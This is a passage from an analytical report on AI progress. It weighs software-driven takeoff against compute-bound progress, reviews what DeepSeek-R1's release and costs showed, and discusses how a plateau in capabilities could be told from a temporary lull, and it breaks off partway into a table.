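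Davidson points out that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas a takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Companies could also reorganise their research around plentiful labour, and fast AI researchers might do so within weeks. He therefore thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

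He thinks compute would then hardly slow the early stages of a takeoff. This is true for a tenfold increase in labour, but for a thousandfold increase the two ends of his range already differ threefold in the table above.

Davidson's best argument is that a software-driven takeoff would increase the supply of experiments as well as research labour. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for such experiments has shrunk over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the stock of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

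Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, objects that a leading laboratory's "small" experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal methods that work only at scale. Davidson's reply also assumes that measured algorithmic progress came from research. If larger training runs produced much of it, the steady trend doesn't show that there were enough experiments.

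Davidson, who set out to rebut the bottleneck argument, gives a 10 to 40% chance that software could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. Anson Ho, who reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026, expects strong compute bottlenecks but still puts the chance of software progress of that size in a year at about 15%, which is within Davidson's range.

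### Gains that appear only at scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that training efficiency had improved roughly 20,000-fold in about a decade. It attributed around a fifth of this gain, on a log scale, to the transformer, but said the share could be larger if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer, one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, an older design. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

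They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the gains are:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7-fold |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold |
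| All together | About 3,360-fold |

The value of the first two changes depends on scale, and together they account for 88% of the total in logarithms. Once someone has invented such a method, efficiency appears to improve every time a company trains a larger model, even without further discoveries. That growth would stop when compute stopped growing, as believers in compute-bound progress expect.

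The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same improved design. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. A signpost based on algorithmic efficiency should therefore specify a scale and a reference model, preferably a recent one.

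These experiments have serious limits. The largest test model had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the conclusions extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues also left out improvements in data and training methods such as reinforcement learning. Ho thinks better data explains much of the progress, partly because capabilities improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute. Gains from data might depend less on scale, which would make a takeoff more plausible.

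Observational data can't yet settle whether algorithmic progress depends on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, had too few suitable models of different sizes to analyse this. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 (2019) by a factor of 700 over seven years. That is about 2.5-fold a year at a fixed, low level of performance, so some gains clearly reach smaller models.

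### Where the two futures predict different things

Four kinds of observation could separate the scenarios. The figures for the trial come from the table of σ values. Values of 1 or more represent takeoff, and the three lower values represent compute-bound progress.

| Observation | Takeoff predicts | Compute-bound progress predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's compute stops growing | Efficiency keeps improving, and its doublings get shorter | Efficiency growth slows |
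| A trial gives teams 100 times the AI labour on the same machines | Output rises at least tenfold | Output rises two- to sixfold |
| Researchers scale up methods that worked in small tests | Most still work, so tests can shrink relative to the largest runs | Many fail, so tests must grow with the largest runs |
| AI labour gets cheaper relative to experiments | Running AI researchers takes a growing share of research spending | Experiments take a growing share |

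A chip shortage or a loss of funding could provide this test by accident, but only if it stalls the compute used for experiments. The flat training compute that Ho describes doesn't qualify, because companies may have been running many more experiments at the time. A laboratory short of compute can also benefit from another laboratory's compute through distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Efficiency gains at a laboratory behind the frontier are therefore weaker evidence for takeoff than the same gains at the frontier.

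**Trials of labour and compute.** Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers can learn little more from existing data and should run experiments instead, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues propose a trial that also varies labour, in which AI labour could replace human labour at lower cost.

AI labour would also make the trial more informative. Doubling a team's labour multiplies output by between 1.3 and 1.5 across the values of σ in the table, and ordinary variation between teams would hide a difference that small. Increasing labour a hundredfold multiplies output by between 2 and 30, depending on σ. A company could do this with AI agents but could hardly do it with people. A short trial might still underestimate σ, because teams would not have had time to change how they work.

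The record so far on whether results from small tests transfer to large models favours compute-bound progress. Multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique, showed little benefit when researchers tested it on small models in 2019 but became important in large ones. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Josephson and his colleagues tested several improvements on a model with 165 million parameters. Three that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5, whereas the literature credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold reduction at large scale.

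This record describes human researchers, but AI might be better at predicting which ideas will scale. Chan and colleagues list better extrapolation from small experiments as one possible way around a compute bottleneck. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed level of skill at extrapolation doesn't affect whether a takeoff happens, so AI would have to keep improving at it to change the outcome.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much experimental compute good judgement can save. The AI system under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run could use one advanced chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions on eight unpublished research tasks, with at least two experts per task, and the best human attempt at each task was the baseline. Anthropic's Claude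 Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

This saving has doubled about every three months among leading models since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The trend supports the takeoff scenario because it shows research skill replacing experimental compute. But the quality of the final results, ignoring the compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. AI is rapidly getting faster at matching experts' results but is improving on those results more slowly.

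Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that fit on a single chip, give quick feedback and have results that are easy to check. Repeating the test with experiments ten and a hundred times larger would distinguish much better between the two scenarios. People who believe in a software-driven takeoff should expect the saving to persist as the experiments grow, while those who believe progress is compute-bound should expect it to shrink.

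Suppose a company splits its research budget equally between AI researchers and experiments, and then the price of AI researchers falls by 90%. If σ is 2, a company that minimises its costs will raise the share it spends on AI researchers to 91%. If σ is 0.5, it will cut that share to 24%, because cheaper ideas make the computers needed to test them more valuable.

OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for internal coding is only weak evidence of the first pattern, because coding agents had recently become useful and their share would have risen from a low level in either scenario. A continued rise after most researchers had adopted them would be better evidence. To show this, companies would need to report spending on salaries, AI researchers, experiments and final training runs separately. Otherwise, an increase that replaced spending on human programmers could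 be mistaken for one that replaced spending on experiments.

### Laboratories' own reports of automation

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI that can match human researchers at equal cost from progress that accelerates without any growth in outside inputs, because the first need not lead to the second. They disagree with I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

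A lab's announcement that AI leads some share of its projects, or does the work of a junior researcher, is therefore consistent with both software-driven takeoff and compute-bound progress. Like the share of code that AI writes, these measures would be informative mainly if they stopped rising at a low level.

Reports of faster progress are more useful, but how well they discriminate depends on the threshold. A laboratory might declare an acceleration once its progress had run at twice the earlier pace for a sustained period. With compute fixed and σ anywhere between 0.71 and 2, three to five times as much labour would be enough to double the pace, so both futures could easily meet that criterion. A fivefold acceleration would discriminate much better, because it would need 12 times the labour if σ is 2, 25 times if it is 1, and about 1,700 times if it is 0.71.

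The laboratory would also have to show that its compute had not grown, because extra chips could speed up its progress in a compute-bound world too.

Even a real acceleration from software may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until the other parts limit the whole. If two steps each use half of the compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.98 times as efficient. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as in making models cheaper to run, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. If a laboratory reported which kinds of improvement its AI had found, outsiders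 could better judge whether an acceleration was likely to last.

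## What did the release of DeepSeek-R1 show?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Many people concluded that AI progress no longer depended on huge amounts of hardware, while others concluded from the same numbers that nothing unusual had happened. The episode is a good test of indicators because we can now compare both views with later events.

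### What R1 matched

DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, a language model it had released the month before. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each question, a program checked them, and training made the answers that beat the group's average more likely. A trial version, R1-Zero, learned without human examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME 2024, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

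OpenAI had already shown that this kind of training works. It released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
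| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek compared R1 with o1 on ten tests, and R1 scored higher on five. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 is hard to access from mainland China, so the test conditions may have differed.

R1 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The time such models take to match the best closed ones is a popular indicator, but it depends heavily on which closed model and which test are used for comparison. R1 came four months after the preview of OpenAI's o1 and five weeks after the December version. On SimpleQA, it scored below GPT-4o from May 2024, which scored 38.2%, so in factual recall it had not caught up with an OpenAI model eight months older.

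### What the cost figures cover

DeepSeek published V3's training cost in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It published R1's own cost only in September 2025, in the supplement to the Nature version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). DeepSeek calculated both costs from hours on Nvidia's H800 chip, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour.

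| Stage | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3, later stages | 124,000 | $0.248 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1 and its training examples | 46,000 | $0.092 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

The last two stages cost $294,000, the figure in the headline of CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, but this is only 5% of the total. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the base model cost about $6 million on top of that.

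Even the total covers only successful runs. DeepSeek states that V3's figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. R1's figure excludes preparatory tests on a smaller model.

The company's total resources were far larger. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 of the more powerful H100s, and that it spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, its parent hedge fund. Running all year, 20,000 chips would provide about 175 million chip hours, so the runs in the table would use less than 2% of that.

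The 2.8 million chip hours reported for V3 are at least plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million for a model of that size. Although the figures are consistent with each other, they could still be false, because outsiders can verify the model's size but not how much text DeepSeek trained it on.

### The market's reaction

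Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, cutting its market value by $593 billion. StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption* reports that this was more than double the previous one-day record.

V3's cost had been public for a month by then, and R1's was not published for another eight months. Investors learned that a cheap base model could be turned into a rival to o1, but they had no new cost figure. The fall is therefore evidence of how investors interpreted the release, and only indirect evidence of DeepSeek's efficiency.

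### Rival interpretations

**Algorithms had made compute less important.** Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that Chinese engineers were finding ways to use limited compute more efficiently, and that US restrictions on chip sales might be speeding up China's progress. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) infers from DeepSeek-V3's short training time that better algorithms could still improve models if growth in compute suddenly stopped.

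**The cost was on trend.** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued this in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that January. He estimated that the cost of training a model of given ability was falling about fourfold a year. He argued that companies spend the savings on better models instead of buying fewer chips, because better models are worth so much. Amodei runs a DeepSeek competitor and wrote the essay to defend export controls, so his interpretation deserves the same caution as DeepSeek's own claims.

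**DeepSeek had caught up using a known method.** Amodei also thought that R1 essentially replicated o1. Reasoning training was so new that small sums still produced large gains, and several companies could afford it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning training improved early models' results on some tests about as much as ten times the training compute would have. On this view, R1 was cheap because DeepSeek adopted OpenAI's approach early. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a forum discussion of the essay, a reader objected that Amodei had ignored R1-Zero, arguably the more important result. Whether R1-Zero was new depends on what the leading companies had already done in private.

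DeepSeek may also have had help from other companies' models. Media reports said that OpenAI researchers suspected it of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged in the paper that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

**Chips were still scarce.** DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. If he was right, DeepSeek became efficient out of necessity and would have done more with more hardware. Amodei doubted that DeepSeek was so short of chips. It reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including weaker models made for China, and he guessed that the major US companies had only two or three times as many.

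These interpretations imply different things about what should have happened next:

| Interpretation | Demand for chips | DeepSeek's distance from the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms replace compute | Falls, or grows more slowly | Stays small |
| Normal cost trend | Keeps growing | Grows once the leaders use the same methods on more chips |
| Catch-up | Keeps growing | Shrinks after each new method becomes known, then grows again |
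| Chip scarcity | Keeps growing | Grows as the restrictions take effect |

Continued growth in chip demand would count against the first interpretation but would not separate the other three.

### How much cheaper should the follower have been?

OpenAI has not published what o1 cost to train, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much R1 saved. The best available comparison is between V3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei puts Sonnet's training cost at "a few $10M's" and says DeepSeek trained V3 seven to ten months later. If that means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 9 times as much to train as V3.

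V3 was also a weaker model, so Amodei allowed another factor of two, which he called generous to DeepSeek. The expected saving is therefore the yearly rate of improvement, adjusted for the delay and then doubled. Published estimates of the yearly rate, collected by Epoch AI's Anson Ho, range from about 3-fold to 20-fold. Ho's own best guess is 10-fold, but he thinks it could be anywhere from 2-fold to 50-fold.

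| Yearly improvement | Saving after 4 months (o1 preview to R1) | Saving after 7 to 10 months | The same, doubled for V3's lower quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.4 | 1.9 to 2.5 | 3.8 to 5.0 |
| 4-fold (Amodei) | 1.6 | 2.2 to 3.2 | 4.5 to 6.3 |
| 10-fold (Ho) | 2.2 | 3.8 to 6.8 | 7.7 to 13.6 |
| 20-fold | 2.7 | 5.7 to 12.1 | 11.5 to 24.3 |

The reported saving of 3.6 to 9 times fits the two slower trends. It barely reaches the range for Ho's best guess and falls short of the fastest trend. This comparison therefore doesn't show a break from the trend.

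Amodei concluded that V3 was on trend at best and probably not even that, which is a little too strong. He expected V3 to be about eight times cheaper, but that assumes a full year of progress. Over the seven to ten months he cites, V3 should have been 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, almost exactly on his trend.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* reaches a very different answer by comparing V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released only five months earlier. Llama needed 30.84 million chip hours, 11 times as many as V3, for comparable or worse results. Even the fastest published trend would explain only a 3.5-fold saving over that period, and an 11-fold gain every five months would amount to more than 300-fold a year.

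But Llama took an unusually large amount of computation to train for its ability. It uses all 405 billion of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for every token. V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only part of the model, and it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, so the ratio of 405 to 37, about 11, accounts for nearly all of the difference in training computation. Researchers had used mixtures of experts in language models for years, although Amodei credits DeepSeek with taking the method further than anyone before. Much of the 11-fold saving therefore reflects Llama's inefficient design rather than five months of improvement in the best methods.

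Ho gives a more extreme example from later in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a monthly trend would imply progress of more than 200 million-fold a year, but one pair of models from different companies can't establish a rate of progress. Comparing models from the same company avoids part of the problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as the company's much older GPT-3 but did substantially better on a broad knowledge test, which implies an improvement of two- to fivefold a year.

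### Why a cheaper follower is weak evidence

A cheaper follower like DeepSeek-R1 is likely in all three scenarios, so its release did little to distinguish between them, even though it seemed to support the idea behind a software-driven takeoff, that better algorithms can replace hardware. If progress is compute-bound, known methods still spread and algorithms still become more efficient. In a plateau, catching up is easiest because the leaders have almost stopped advancing. A takeoff makes a follower slightly less likely, since a leader with accelerating research might pull away.

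The next table gives illustrative probabilities for this observation and for two that would have been more informative.

| Observation | Takeoff | Compute-bound | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a year, another company matches a new frontier model on several tests with a cheaper final run | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| A company sets a clear frontier record with less total research compute than the previous record holder | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
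| A company with a tenth of the leaders' compute stays level with them for two years | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

With the priors from the earlier worked example, the cheaper follower lowers the probability of takeoff from 0.30 to about 0.28, whereas a frontier record set with less research compute would raise it from 0.30 to 0.73.

Setting a new record in ability is more informative than matching an existing one, partly because distillation lets a developer reach an existing level with less compute but, as Epoch AI notes, doesn't give access to higher levels. Counting total research compute also prevents a company from looking efficient by leaving out its failed experiments, some of which may have been necessary to find a training method that uses less compute.

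Two years of parity would mainly suggest a plateau, raising its probability from 0.20 to 0.49. It would also favour takeoff over compute-bound progress by 2.5 to 1, because a company with so little hardware should fall behind if hardware limits progress.

Both observations depend on knowing how much compute each company used. If outsiders could identify a lower-compute record correctly only 80% of the time, its likelihood ratio for takeoff over compute-bound progress would fall from 5 to 1.8. An independent audit of DeepSeek's total research compute would therefore have been more useful than another benchmark score.

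### What happened afterwards

Attempts to replicate R1 made the distillation explanation less likely. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the Nature paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure R1 wasn't trained on OpenAI examples. But other laboratories' results suggested that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them. The replications are less informative about indirect help, since the training data of any base model trained on the recent web also includes text written by other companies' models.

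R1 also made it easier for others to catch up. DeepSeek trained six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that an intermediate version of R1 had solved. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. This supports the view that a method spreads quickly once someone has shown that it works. A short open-weight lag may therefore reflect how easily ideas spread, rather than how little compute is needed to discover them.

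SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek had ordered many more of the H20 chips that Nvidia makes for China. CTV News reported that the company and its founder had largely disappeared from public view by September 2025, apart from a few further releases. The most publicised record of 2026, GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath, came from OpenAI, one of the world's largest buyers of computing power. That is what we would expect if computing power limits progress, but a single record is weak evidence because a takeoff could also begin at a company with plenty of chips.

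Investors' fears about chip demand proved wrong. Within weeks, Nvidia's shares were down only 1% for the month, according to *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies*. Combined capital spending by the largest technology companies also kept growing rapidly in 2026. This counts against the idea that cheaper training would shrink the chip market, and fits Amodei's argument that companies spend their savings on better models.

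Amodei also predicted that the period in which several companies could produce good reasoning models would end quickly as training budgets grew, and that export controls would greatly widen the hardware gap. His prediction could become a signpost if it had a date and a threshold. For example, an observer could record at the end of each year how many months DeepSeek's best model trails the first closed model with the same ECI score. A lag that grew from four months to twelve as the hardware gap widened would favour compute-bound progress. If the lag stayed near four months while the leaders kept improving at their earlier rate, and DeepSeek wasn't distilling their models, that would support the view that algorithms can make up for missing chips.

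## How can a plateau be told from a temporary lull?

A slowdown in AI progress may be a plateau, which lasts, or a lull, after which progress returns to its earlier rate. The two look the same in their first months, so an observer needs to know how long a slowdown must last before it counts as evidence of a plateau, and what other evidence could settle the question sooner.

### Why the early part of a curve can't settle it

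People often picture a plateau as an S-curve, which grows exponentially at first, then levels off at a ceiling. The next table compares two invented paths for the time horizon. One doubles every four months, and the other starts at the same rate but has a ceiling of 16 hours.

| Months from the turning point | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| −8 | 4 hours | 3.2 hours |
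| −4 | 8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 0 | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| +4 | 32 hours | 10.7 hours |
| +8 | 64 hours | 12.8 hours |

Four months before the turning point, the S-curve is only a third lower than the exponential. Measurement error can easily hide a difference of that size. METR (2026), for example, gave one recent model a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Nobody knows the true growth rate in advance either, so fitting an exponential to the bending data would just give a slightly lower growth rate.

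A visible bend in a curve isn't enough to tell whether growth is about to end. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of an epidemic under lockdown to Spain's coronavirus figures for March 2020, when growth was already slowing. The lockdown brought the epidemic to a peak in 26% of the courses that fitted the data and only slowed its growth in the rest. The epidemic did peak, around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the peak doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was wrong.

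Better data would not have removed the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues also generated perfect data from their own model, using values that imply a doubling time of under two days before the lockdown and, long after it, about a month, so the epidemic slows sharply but keeps growing. A fit to the early part of these data still gave a 3% chance that the lockdown would control the epidemic.

After AI progress slows, it could plateau, recover, or continue steadily at a lower rate. If progress is limited by compute, a slowdown in hardware growth would lead to the third outcome.

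### Two curves through METR's data

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) fitted an exponential to its time-horizon data. It argued that the early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, and that without evidence that the trend is levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to 15 leading models in METR's data. The curve's turning point was 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

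That comparison favours the S-curve unfairly, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their curve by minimising errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. If a curve misses a 160-minute horizon by 10% and a four-minute horizon by half, the squared errors are 256 and 4, so the fit depends almost entirely on the newest models, which have the longest horizons. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested it only on the data they had fitted it to. They accept that the data alone can't rule out either curve, and say they wanted to show that a plateau was plausible.

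Their more detailed model multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for what reasoning training adds. The first has its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. Growth looks exponential while the second curve takes over from the first, then ends unless there is another breakthrough. This model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so readings before then would be of little use for telling the two apart.

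The simpler S-curve failed sooner. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the next model released after the analysis landed well off the curve. It also cites other premature forecasts of levelling off, including repeated predictions that solar power growth was about to slow. Forecasters close to the data have made similar mistakes. A METR researcher who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence published predictions for 2026 on 14 January and within weeks found those for software engineering much too conservative.

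These cases show that people often call a plateau too early, but they don't show what share of plateau calls are wrong, because nobody has counted the correct ones. Astral Codex Ten itself gives the example of the airspeed record, which did level off after several generations of engines. The new model refuted only one particular S-curve. Someone can always fit another with a later turning point, just as a forecaster can move a date each time it passes. An S-curve is a testable prediction only if its author fixes the ceiling and the date beforehand.

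A fairer test would be to hold back the later data and check which curve predicts them best. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with eight curves and four measures of ability. On three measures, including the ECI and METR's horizon, progress had sped up, and separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted the later data best. But none of the eight curves levels off, so we can't tell from this study how well an S-curve would have done.

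### Counting the months without a record

Companies release models one at a time, so the best score on any index stays flat between records even when underlying progress is steady. An observer therefore has to compare the length of a flat stretch with the usual time between records.

Epoch AI's table lists 17 models that took the lead on the ECI between February 2024 and June 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives the same number of changes, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Seventeen changes in 28 months is one every 1.65 months on average. If records came at random at that rate, the chance of waiting at least t months for the next one would be e^(−t/1.65), which is 0.16 for three months and 0.03 for six.

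Even if a plateau were certain to produce such gaps, the likelihood ratios in its favour would be only about 6 for a three-month gap and 38 for a six-month gap. The six-month figure is too high for several reasons.

**Records don't come at a constant rate.** From June 2024 to March 2025, three consecutive gaps lasted 84, 96 and 104 days. Under the random model, the chance that three given gaps would all last at least 84 days is about 1 in 150. GPT-4's lead lasted 352 days, from March 2023 to February 2024, and the model predicts a gap that long less than once in a thousand gaps. Progress resumed each time. Of the 17 completed gaps, only GPT-4's lead lasted more than six months, a frequency of about 6%. That would make the ratio at most 17, though a frequency based on a single case is very rough.

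**Records can still occur during a plateau.** GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 by only 0.3 points. If the chance of going six months without even a tiny record were 40% during a plateau, the ratio would fall to about 7.

**A plateau is unlikely to have started in any particular half-year.** Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. Rapid AI progress has lasted about seven years, which gives a 22% chance that it ends within the next two. The same rule gives about 7% for six months, or odds of 1 to 14. Starting from those odds, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 38 in favor of a plateau would raise its probability to 73%, but a ratio of 7 would raise it only to 33%.

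The start of a gap can be uncertain too. In the table above, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June 2026 with 162.5 points. In another edition of Epoch AI's data, it scores 161.0, just below a model OpenAI had released 47 days earlier, so it did not take the lead. Companies can also lengthen a gap on purpose, as with the pauses of 2026, and such a gap is not evidence that further training would fail.

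Counting records also ignores the size of each gain. Across the three long gaps between records in 2024 and 2025, the best score rose from 130.0 to 144.6, about 19 points a year, which is faster than the average since. Progress on this index did stall while GPT-4 led, since the model that replaced it scored only 0.3 points more. Anyone who defined a plateau as a gain of less than two points in a year would have wrongly declared one in early 2024.

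### The "wall" of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, news reports described disappointing results from larger training runs at several leading companies, and many people concluded that progress from scaling had plateaued. Their argument was mainly about pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm a plateau but was almost exactly on the trend for models without reasoning training. It scored 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), five points below o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. GPT-4 is a fairer comparison because it also had no reasoning training. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points more than GPT-4 after nearly two years, a gain of 5.8 points a year, and Epoch AI puts the trend for models without reasoning training at 6 points a year. GPT-4.5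 looked like a failure because reasoning models were improving by 14 points a year.

Overall progress had sped up before the reports appeared. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, and that the growth of METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Nobody could have seen this clearly in November 2024, because both results depend on models that came later.

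The argument resurfaced in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed many people who had expected another leap like GPT-4. In response, Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with those from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found dramatic improvements in both cases on the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

Part of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from which model it was compared with. It scored 24 points more than GPT-4, but only 2.5 more than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months before. When companies release models often, each one improves only a little on the last, whatever the trend. The pessimists did have some evidence, because GPT-5's gain over o1 was 11.5 points a year, slightly below the trend. The best score then rose by 12.5 points in the ten months to June 2026, or about 15 a year.

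The people who thought AI progress had reached a limit may have been right about pre-training. In Ge and colleagues' model, growth in basic ability slows from November 2024, although GPT-4.5, released three months later, was still close to the earlier trend. But they were wrong to infer a plateau in AI as a whole from the limits of one method, because another method that few scenarios had included was just beginning to work.

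### Evidence about causes

It takes many months of trend data to tell a plateau from a lull, but evidence about the cause of a slowdown may come sooner. If progress stalls because extra compute no longer helps, each tenfold increase in training compute should add less capability than before. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of 4.5 ECI points per doubling, which implies about 15 points per tenfold increase.

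The return to training compute is best measured by comparing models from the same company. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much training compute as GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored three points lower. That probably reflects differences between the companies rather than a negative return to compute. DeepSeek's models allow a better comparison because outsiders can estimate their compute more reliably.

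| DeepSeek model | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| R1, May 2025 version | 4.0 | 142.0 |
| V3.2, December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| V4-Pro, April 2026 | 9.7 | 149.2 |

The score rose by 4.5 points with almost no extra compute, then by only 2.8 when compute more than doubled. The extra compute alone should have added about 5.4 points in the second step. Within the margins of error, the second gain could be anywhere from zero to about six points, and three months later DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored 154.4. One disappointing model from one company is therefore weak evidence of a plateau.

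The results of the largest new training runs matter most, because they test whether more compute still helps. A year without records is much weaker evidence of a plateau if no company attempted a larger run. The AI Futures Project estimates, with some uncertainty, that none did in 2025.

Simultaneous failures at several companies would be stronger evidence of a plateau than a single failure. A large training run can fail because of a software fault or badly chosen data, even when progress is otherwise healthy. Suppose this happens a quarter of the time. If failures were independent, three companies would all fail only 1.6% of the time. But companies hire from one another, use similar methods and buy the same chips, so 5% is a more cautious figure.

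A shortage of human-written data, by contrast, should stall progress first in fields where answers are hard to check. Developers can generate new training problems most easily in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI notes that the recent acceleration is concentrated in these two fields and may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. It found no acceleration on its fourth measure, an unusually restrictive coding test. But uneven progress is also normal, so a stall in every field would be much more informative than a stall in only some.

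The next table gives illustrative probabilities for observations made during a year of slow progress.

| Observation | Plateau | Lull | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
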